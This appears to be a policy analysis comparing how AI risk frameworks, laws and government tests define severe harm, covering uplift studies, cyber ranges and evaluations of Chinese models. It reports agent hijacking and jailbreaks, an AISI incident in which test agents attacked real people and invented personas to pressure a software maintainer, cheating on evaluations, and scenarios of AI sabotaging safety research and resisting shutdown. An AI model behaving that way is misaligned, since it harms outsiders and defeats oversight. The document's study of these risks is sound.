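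A severity threshold that counts only harm from a single incident works well when the referent is the state, because governments prepare for attacks, explosions and blackouts and have emergency services to respond to them. It works badly when the referent is the individual, because people can lose their security slowly and silently, as UNDP noted in 1994.

A rule that counts only harm from a single incident can also exclude dangers to the species. Governments and companies might hand one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason, until people can no longer take the decisions back. Humanity would then have lost control of its future without any incident that a regulator could date. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's policy have no single-incident rule, so they leave more room for such dangers.

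### Listed causes

A change to harm B shows that the single-incident rule is not its only obstacle. Suppose a chain of hospitals uses the model to calculate doses, and one morning it gets them wrong and gravely injures 1,000 patients. That is a single incident, and it is far above the limit of 50. It would still probably fall outside California's definition, which covers only three kinds of cause:

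- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute lists weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of control and certain crimes, so a wrong dose does not count. Weapons and cyberattacks are traditional concerns of national security, and evasion of control matters most to people who worry about the human species. The listed crimes have individual victims, but they count only if the model acted without oversight and either hurt more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in losses. The statute also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so if American officials lawfully used a model in a way that hurt many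 people, the harm would not count.

New York's original list was a little wider because it included unsupervised acts by a model that would be crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person committed them. The bill had no single-incident rule, so a prosecutor might have stretched it to cover harm B if the chatbot's advice was reckless enough. Moving to California's wording rules that out.

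Even within one law, the cause of a harm can matter more than its size. SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state, including loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. A developer would have to report a single injury caused by loss of control, but the law doesn't require it to report a single injury caused by a model's bad medical advice. Lawmakers presumably saw loss of control as a warning of something much worse.

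### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has published an unusually explicit account of how it chooses what to test. It sets out five criteria, which it says draw partly on Meta's framework. If the risk from a capability meets all five, OpenAI calls the capability a "Tracked Category" and measures it for each major new model.

The risk must be *plausible*, meaning someone can describe a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm. All three invented harms could meet this criterion. A doctor could describe the path for B in a sentence, but the path for C is a chain of events that nobody has seen.

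It must be *measurable*, so that testers can find or build capability evaluations that closely track the potential for harm. B meets this criterion poorly. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one user in a million, testers would have to simulate about three million users. They could find the flaw much faster by asking about the right illness, but they would need to know which one it was.

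It must be *severe*, in the sense of thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars. This criterion excludes A.

The harm must be *net new*, meaning that without frontier AI, people using tools from about 2021 could not have caused it at the same scale or cost, or the particular attacker could not have caused it. Bad medical advice long predates AI, which counts against B. But no earlier adviser had a billion patients, and because OpenAI mentions scale, someone could argue that B qualifies on that basis.

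Finally, the harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel it at once or that it has become inevitable because there is no feasible way to remedy it. C clearly qualifies. With B, the developer can correct the chatbot once somebody notices the pattern, which prevents most of the later injuries, but the harm is irremediable for a woman who has already lost her sight. Whether B passes therefore depends on whether the criterion applies to each person harmed or to all users together, which OpenAI does not discuss. The criterion appears to concern the total harm, in which case B probably fails.

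OpenAI has also used these criteria to move nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower tier, the "Research Categories", which it studies but does not test in the same regular way. The criteria therefore do not simply favour large-scale dangers over personal ones. The company explained that much of the necessary information is secret, and that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Since a nuclear explosion is about as severe as a harm can be, the obstacle was mostly measurement and access.

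OpenAI also moved autonomous replication, in which a model survives, copies itself and resists being shut down, from the tracked capabilities to the same tier because it considered the threat models immature, even though such replication is a danger to the human species. It removed persuasion from the framework altogether, saying that it did not fit the criteria.

OpenAI made AI self-improvement a Tracked Category, and seems to have applied its first criterion generously. It wrote that a rapid acceleration of AI progress could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". It is unclear how anyone identified a causal path to consequences that are hard to predict. The path may be that faster progress would make every other danger arrive sooner, before people have prepared for it. That concern is reasonable, but the path is much vaguer than the one from a wrong dose to an injured patient.

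### The European definition

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without setting a minimum number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach, or because of actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

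In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that turns this into a procedure. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Under that chapter, a developer must always treat four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also list other risks that could come from its model, under the same five headings as in the Act, from public health to society as a whole. It then decides which of these are systemic, using evidence about the model and similar ones and considering how each risk behaves, including how quickly it could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. One heading is fundamental rights, which in EU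 law include privacy and freedom from discrimination, so this part of the procedure can bring harms to individuals back into the assessment.

Harm B is more likely to qualify under this definition than under any of the others. It concerns public health, and a flaw that reaches a billion users has spread at scale. But the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, and weaker models give bad medical advice too, probably more of it. A developer could therefore classify B as an ordinary product defect. A critic might answer that people follow a very capable model's advice more readily, which makes its rare mistakes more dangerous.

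| | A: an attack that kills 200 | B: 1,000 separate injuries a year | C: the death of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Too small | Large enough from the second year, but probably fails other criteria | Yes, if testers can measure the capability behind it |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | No, separate incidents and not a listed category | Yes |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Probably too small | No | Yes |
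| California, SB 53 | Yes | No, separate incidents and not a listed cause | Yes, if the risk is "material" |
| New York, as passed in June 2025 | Yes | Only if the chatbot's conduct would be a crime | Yes, if the AI system's conduct would be a crime |
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes | Possibly, as a risk to public health | Yes |

In practice, existing tests cover harm A better than the table suggests. A test of whether a model helps novices make chemical or biological weapons would reveal much of the danger, whether the eventual attack killed 200 people or 20,000. OpenAI and Anthropic both have capability thresholds for such weapons, so their tests offer some protection against A, even though A is too small for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and probably for Anthropic's policy. They offer no such protection against B, because none of the tests on their lists covers a similar harm.

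OpenAI has so far published little evidence of a search for further risks. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which it describes as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code, covers exactly the four risks that the Code names. It estimates severity and probability for all of them except manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The document describes manipulation mainly in terms of influence operations and election interference, and contains little about individuals.

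An outsider cannot tell from the public summary whether OpenAI considered other risks, such as discrimination or mental health, and rejected them, or never considered them seriously. A public summary can leave things out, and under the Code developers send fuller reports on their models to the Commission's AI Office.

Some frameworks go beyond the four risks. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that automates research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement. Both additions concern threats to states or to humanity as a whole, and neither would help evaluators find a chatbot that treats patients worse because of their names.

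### The case for a high bar

OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks receive attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic similarly wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, instead of expanding it to cover every obligation. This argument is serious because a company has a limited number of people who can run a difficult biology test. Daily complaints from users could easily take all their time, since a pandemic that has not happened produces no complaints.

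A high threshold also makes a company's commitment to pause more credible. If every flaw that hurt a few users required a pause, the company would either pause constantly or start ignoring its own rule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and said that the largest planned run remained on hold. The reasons were the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

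The same episode shows that a company can focus on the right catastrophe and still look for it in too few places. Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered most dangerous, and had not covered every training run and every use of models with tools. Afterwards it widened the monitoring considerably.

Irreversibility is probably the best reason to treat C differently. A developer can learn from the first cases of B and correct the model, but nobody could do that after human extinction. This is a good argument for testing against C before release and relying more on monitoring for B, provided somebody does the monitoring. In a country with 60 million users, B would produce about 60 cases a year, spread over many hospitals. Each doctor would see one at most and would have little reason to suspect a chatbot. The developer may be the only party with the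 records needed to notice the pattern.

Defenders of high thresholds can also point out that a harm missing from a company's safety framework may still be addressed elsewhere. Laws on product safety, medical devices, data protection and discrimination already deal with smaller harms, and companies work on them outside their safety frameworks. OpenAI says its wider safety work addresses many harms below the severe level, and Anthropic mentions its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

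Lawsuits offer weaker protection than conditions on release, because they normally begin after the injury. The victim also has to show that the chatbot caused it, which is hard when the same thing happened to only one user in a million. For risks covered by its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model until safeguards have made the risk acceptable. The framework sets no such condition for harms outside its categories, however many people they injure in total.

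Medicines regulators instead look at how often a side effect occurs among the people who take a drug. In Europe, a side effect that affects fewer than one patient in 10,000 is "very rare". Harm B is a hundred times rarer than that. A side effect with the same rate would be listed near the end of a drug's leaflet, and Harm B is a large harm only because a billion people use the same product.

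## Evaluations that protect the state

National security analysts often express risk as several factors multiplied together. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security, uses the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Threat covers the actors who could cause harm, along with their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence is the damage that would follow.

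The formula multiplies its terms, so if any term is zero, the risk is zero. An analyst who takes "threat" to mean a hostile person or government will find no risk in a chatbot that hurts its users by mistake, however many it hurts. The Federation reads the formula more broadly and accepts that an AI system could become the threat if people lost control of it.

The narrow reading is easier to turn into a test. Testers name an adversary and an asset, such as a power grid or the population of a city. They then measure uplift, which is how much the AI model increases the adversary's ability to harm the asset compared with a baseline, such as the internet without the model.

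### Uplift in biology and chemistry

Suppose a government fears that a terrorist with no scientific training will use a chatbot to make a biological weapon. To measure this risk, testers give volunteers without laboratory experience a safe task that needs similar skills. All the volunteers can use the internet, and a randomly chosen group also gets the AI model. Graders don't know who had the model. The same design works for chemical weapons with a different task.

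Testers can report uplift as a ratio or as a difference, which can leave very different impressions. If one volunteer in 100 succeeds without the model and three in 100 succeed with it, the model has tripled the success rate, but 97 in 100 still fail. At those rates, the model would add about 20 successful attacks if there were 1,000 real attackers, but probably none if there were ten. Uplift studies can't measure how many attackers there are, which is one reason governments combine them with intelligence.

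Anthropic published the results of such a study when it released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model scored 63%.

The research organisation Active Site tested whether AI also helps novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports its randomised trial, in which 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. In the group with AI models, 5.2% completed the whole sequence, against 6.6% of the group with only the internet. The sequence was too hard for almost everyone (about four people finished in the AI group and five in the other), so it could hardly have revealed a modest uplift. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. Pooling the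 tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered success, to 2.62.

These results are compatible, since a model may help people describe a procedure much more than it helps them carry it out. Both studies used models from 2025, and today's models are considerably stronger, so the laboratory result is not very reassuring about a model released now.

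The choice of baseline can change the result as much as the choice of model. OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates capable chatbots. A tester who instead compares a model with today's internet, where volunteers can use last year's chatbots, will find less uplift, even if the new model is the most dangerous so far. If each of ten successive models raised the success rate by a fifth over the one before, no single increase would look alarming, but the success rate would rise about sixfold in total.

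Some biological tests do not use volunteers. In October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of whether AI coding agents can rebuild specialised biology software from a published paper. If they can, restricting access to the original software gives less protection. AISI also examined whether developers can make open biological models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. The method was effective and selective, but further training could sometimes undo it.

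### Staged cyberattacks

Cyber tests can be more realistic, because testers can build a computer network and let a model attack it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The adversary is anyone who might download a model. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and ban users, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

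AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, sorted by the experience a person would need, from some technical background to more than ten years in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

The second kind was a "cyber range", a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On this range, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has only a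 few ranges.

Open-weight models may not keep up at this pace. Two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched only models that came before them.

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of the range "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the range in one of ten attempts. On 41 tasks about flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the strongest models achieved on about 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the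 attacks. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison does not show how much each model could help a member of the public.

"The Last Ones" has no active defenders, does not penalize a model for setting off alarms, and includes a route that its designers built for an attacker to find. A model that completes it can probably break into a small, badly defended company once someone has given it a way in, but the result is much weaker evidence that the model could break into a well-guarded ministry.

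### Tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 the American counterpart, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the result as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI".

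NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* counts two main weaknesses as security shortcomings. The first is agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, so that the agent abandons its user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and gave away their users' passwords. The second weakness is jailbreaking, which means getting round a model's refusals. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

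CAISI also treated censorship as a possible risk to developers, consumers and national security. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. It also measured cost and adoption, and reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

The hijacking test is useful whichever referent one prefers, because a stolen password harms an individual. The other measures depend more on taking the state as the referent. Downloads are a security problem only for someone who worries about relying on a rival's technology. The published findings cover only one government's narratives, so a reader cannot tell whether any of the seven models favours another government's account of events.

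CAISI's later work on DeepSeek comes closer to measuring who is ahead. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, puts that model about eight months behind the leading American ones. CAISI used a method from school exams, with models as the pupils and tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from many models' results, then looked for an older American model with an ability similar to DeepSeek's. On its scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 12 times as high.

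AISI put the same DeepSeek model five months behind on its short cyber tasks. This doesn't contradict CAISI's figure, which combines five subjects, including mathematics and natural science. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, whereas an American official may see it as a lead to protect. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro covered capability and cost but not hijacking, jailbreaking or censorship, so it is more useful for protecting that lead than for deciding whether the model is safe to use.

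The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. President Trump had told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page sets out the centre's mandate to evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre must also compare American and adversary systems, look for hidden malicious behaviour in adversary systems, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The last task gives it a commercial interest in how American models compare with others.

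### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* calls for tests of only the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, decides which models exceed the threshold.

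The departments also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". That release may come well before the public one. The government and the developer choose the partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. The order rules out any compulsory licence or permit, so a developer can still release a model that is above the threshold.

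The order has no section on biological weapons, loss of control or harm to users. Biological and chemical tests fall under the centre's separate mandate, so the order does not describe all American testing. Although the order was written to protect the nation, it also benefits individuals indirectly. It lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should get better defensive tools, and patients benefit if their hospital keeps running.

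The tests are hard to judge because the government has published so little about them. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials had met the August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the measures used in the tests were also secret. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's key role without naming the participating companies, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit and the advocacy group Protect Democracy was criticising the framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

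At the end of September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on further voluntary standards. These include independent audits and protection against models that get into systems unintentionally, which can happen without a hostile user.

### What drops out

| | Adversary | What testers want to protect | Baseline | What they measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift study in biology | An untrained attacker | The population | The internet without the model | Success with and without the model |
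| AISI on open-weight models | Anyone who downloads a model | Computer networks | Earlier closed models | Months of lag |
| NIST on DeepSeek, 2025 | China; criminals who hijack agents | American users and America's lead | American models | Successful attacks, party narratives, cost, adoption |
| White House order, June 2026 | Foreign adversaries and criminals | Government systems and infrastructure | Secret | Advanced cyber capabilities |

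The adversary in these tests is never the government that ordered them, though there is no technical reason for this. Researchers could run an uplift study with police officers as volunteers and measure how much faster a model lets them search a million private messages for critics of the government, but few governments would want to pay for it. The NSA also both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so a model whose high hacking score worries the agency's defenders may also appeal to its spies.

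Military targeting is another gap in these evaluations. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) draws on press investigations to describe how the Israeli military used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations when choosing targets in Gaza, although such models were known to be less accurate in Arabic. Another algorithm estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data but did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones.

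A capability evaluation would not catch these errors, because its testers look for dangerous skills and take a low score as reassuring. A low score on Arabic is dangerous when an army relies on the model to decide whom to bomb. The victims are also foreigners, whom the army's government has the least political reason to protect. Foreigners sometimes benefit from state-led tests, for example when AISI publishes a warning that companies outside Britain can also read. But they get that protection only when it also suits the government that paid for the test.

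Accidents can be left out for a different reason, which is that nobody intends them, but an Australian exercise included them. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes how 64 experts in AI and governance assessed five threats with the method of Britain's National Risk Assessment, which governments can use to compare dangers as different as pandemics and terrorism. The five threats included "unreliable agent actions", in which people rely on an AI agent that is incompetent or makes things up, and an agent that exceeds its authority.

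The experts estimated how likely each threat was to cause more than nine deaths or over $20 million in costs within five years. They gave top priority to easier access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which they considered 40–50% likely to cause harm on that scale. If it did, they expected 201 to 1,000 deaths, or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage, a year. They put the likelihood for loss of control at 10–20%. The article gives no separate figure for unreliable agents, but it ranks all five threats above traditional dangers such as terrorist attacks on public transport.

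These are expert opinions rather than test results, and experts who agree to assess AI threats may worry about them more than most. Even so, the exercise shows that the state referent can include accidents if assessors start from damage to the country instead of from an enemy. The threshold is far lower than the 50 casualties in Californian law, but it still leaves out many small harms. If every Australian used a chatbot with a flaw that gravely injured one user in a million each year, fewer than 30 people a year would be injured. Without deaths, the flaw would count only if those injuries cost more than $20 million.

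### Does security talk weaken safety standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, argue that the language of national security and an AI arms race is eroding standards that engineers spent decades building. They argue that this makes the state itself less safe.

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power, distinguished a society's risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will accept, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody has to act. He also described two ways of valuing harm. Someone who values individuals will consider it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each. Starr thought that autocracies and militaries care too much about large disasters that threaten the regime, whereas democracies weigh both kinds of harm. In a democracy,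 experts should estimate the risk and let elected representatives and regulators decide how much of it to accept.

According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies have taken over that decision. The companies use terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case", but change their meaning. A traditional safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Aviation regulators, for instance, approve a specific aircraft design against set requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. AI developers instead test a model on general tasks and present the scores as evidence about its safety.

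Khlaaf and Myers West argue that once "safety" means speculation about a model's intentions, politicians can dismiss it. They cite Vice President Vance's Paris speech, in which he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and almost immediately called for reliable power plants, which depend on safety engineering.

Safety engineers also set numerical limits on failure, which AI testing mostly lacks. A protective system at the lowest recognised level may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than 0.01%. As a rough comparison, the American models in CAISI's jailbreaking tests answered 8% of malicious requests, which would put their refusals at the lowest level. DeepSeek answered 94% and would not qualify for any level. If anything, the comparison understates how often the safeguards would fail, because a real attacker can keep trying until something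 works.

The argument is strongest when a company or ministry uses a general capability score to show that a model is fit for military work. Armies already had standards for testing such equipment, so a model that skips them is held to a lower standard. The argument is weaker against uplift studies and cyber ranges, which test what an enemy could do with a model rather than whether the model is reliable. Chatbots on public sale had no established safety threshold to weaken, and security testing added a check where there had been almost none. Khlaaf and Myers West were writing in April 2025, when they could dismiss many claims about dangerous capabilities as speculative. That is no longer possible in cybersecurity, because several models have completed an attack on a simulated company network.

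Defenders of security-led testing argue that governments have secret knowledge and better access to models. AISI argued in October 2024 that state-backed evaluators have unique capability and expertise for assessing national security risks. This is convincing for weapons, because a civilian tester may not know which answer would remove a real obstacle, and the people who do know cannot say so publicly. OpenAI gave a similar reason for no longer routinely testing nuclear risks itself. Developers also let AISI switch off safeguards that ordinary researchers have to work around, so it can measure a model's full ability.

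Both advantages are real, but they justify less secrecy than the American government has chosen. Officials have good reason to hide the questions in a weapons test, but it is less clear why they should hide which kinds of harm they test for or which companies take part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written about the June order, argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs solely on trust in institutions. The order partly meets Khlaaf and Myers West's objection because it has a public official, rather than a company, set the threshold. But that official runs a spy agency and sets the threshold in secret, while Khlaaf and Myers West want open deliberation.

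### When the test endangered people

In July 2026, AISI's special access itself created a danger. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a comparison of two cyber ranges in which seven models made 122 attempts. The testers had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and connected the agents to the open internet to let them download tools as a human attacker would. On 28 July the security team noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped the tests within about an hour.

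The agents acted against real people and organisations in ten of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on somebody's vigilance.

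The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, which leaves nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate may not hold elsewhere. The filters were off, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe that it could not solve the task legitimately. The mistake is only part of the explanation, because some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The runs were also not independent, since later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI could not say for certain when the agent knew that it was dealing with real people.

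AISI had set up the test to learn what a human attacker could do with these models. The software maintainers were neither the adversary nor the asset, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary before. AISI had also decided that internet access was an acceptable risk when it was testing earlier, weaker models, and it admits that it did not revisit the decision soon enough. It had a warning on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, when it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

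The testers could have reduced the danger while keeping the state as the referent, and AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun to introduce live monitoring. It has also based a test on the accident, and in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

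## Evaluations that protect humanity as a whole

AISI could count its agents' attacks on real people because the attacks had already happened. Evaluators who want to protect humanity cannot count cases of human extinction or permanent loss of control over AI, because there have been none. Doctors know that high blood pressure is dangerous because they have followed large numbers of patients and counted the strokes. AI evaluators can measure possible warning signs, but they have no past catastrophes to check them against, and after the first one it would be too late to use the result.

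Evaluators therefore test for precursors, the abilities or tendencies that a model would probably show before it could contribute to such an outcome. This works well for weak models, because a model that loses track of its task after ten minutes will not take over a company or the world. Once a model can work alone for days, evaluators also have to ask whether it would do harm, whether anyone would notice in time, and whether people could undo the damage.

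### From the feared outcome to a test

Anthropic's policy describes a danger that, in simplified form, begins with a company using AI systems for much of its research, including research on the safety of its next model. One system sabotages that work and nobody notices. The company then deploys the flawed successor everywhere, and people find out too late that they cannot correct it.

| Link | In this scenario | How it can fail |
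|---|---|---|
| Feared outcome | People permanently lose control of AI | Nobody has seen it, so evaluators may picture the wrong disaster |
| Necessary steps | Sabotage, no correction, wide use of the successor | Another route may not need these steps |
| Stand-in for a step | Skill at planting a subtle flaw (capability), or how often a model does so (propensity) | The stand-in may be easier or harder than the real step |
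| Test | Several hundred staged programming tasks | Testers may run too few trials or fail to get the model's best performance |
| Inference back to the outcome | "The risk is low" | The steps may share a cause, or conditions may change after the test |

The last link can fail even if every test is good, because a model skilled enough for the first step toward an outcome may be skilled enough for the others. Suppose the outcome needs four steps and evaluators give each a 10% chance. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance of all four is one in 10,000, the yearly chance assigned earlier to harm C, the invented case of extinction. If success at the first step made each later step 80% likely, the chance would be about 5%, or about 500 times higher.

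Precursors can also cause false alarms. A model that is good at planting flaws in software is probably good at finding them too, so its score may rise simply because it has become a better programmer.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic counts existential threats as catastrophic risks, and two thresholds in version 3.4 of its policy apply most directly when the security referent is the human species.

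One of Anthropic's thresholds covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Anthropic considers the threshold met if such systems could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly and greatly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The harm is therefore an increase in the odds, which no one can observe directly, and sabotage could meet this definition even if the catastrophe never followed.

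Whether a model crosses this threshold depends on its setting as well as the model itself. The same model could be below the threshold in a sealed laboratory and above it once a company lets it edit the code that trains its successor. Testing the model alone cannot show whether it has crossed the threshold, so Anthropic also describes its monitoring and its models' tendencies in periodic Risk Reports.

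The other threshold concerns automated research. For now, Anthropic assesses only research on AI itself, partly because it is easier to assess than other fields and partly because faster AI progress could quickly bring on all the other dangers. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, with further acceleration likely if the trend continues.

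The doubling rule is stricter than it may sound, because each year's gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year triple the computing power they use and triple what they get out of each unit, for an "effective scale-up" of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the scale-up becomes 9 × 9 = 81 rather than 18. At *r* times the normal rate, it is 9 to the power *r*.

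Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the rule refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

The baseline is progress "in the absence of significant AI contributions", which is getting harder to estimate because Anthropic's researchers now use AI every day. The rule partly addresses this by also requiring double the fastest pace that Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. But someone still has to judge how much of any speed-up came from AI and how much from extra staff and computers.

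### How Anthropic judged its own models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. Its assessment of misalignment rests on eight claims. A model is misaligned, roughly, if its internal processing influences its output in a way that a reasonable and fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Among the eight claims, Anthropic holds that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment that is both unknown and "pervasive" (appearing across a wide range of inputs) is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that staff would prevent catastrophic harm.

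Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary, quotes the reasoning that connects these claims. Anthropic treats each part of the risk as a product:

Risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

The formula is sound, but Anthropic uses words in it instead of numbers. One reader may take "very unlikely" to mean one in 100 and another one in 10,000, so their risk estimates would differ a hundredfold even if they agreed on the harm. Mowshowitz also doubts that any strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium" risk. Much of the argument depends on the claim that current models are unlikely to be able to get round human oversight unnoticed, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

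In a pilot report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from Anthropic's models "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still support "very low". In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". The company raised the rating because it was less sure of its assessment, not because a model had crossed a test threshold. That is a sensible reason, but it means the rating partly measures Anthropic's confidence.

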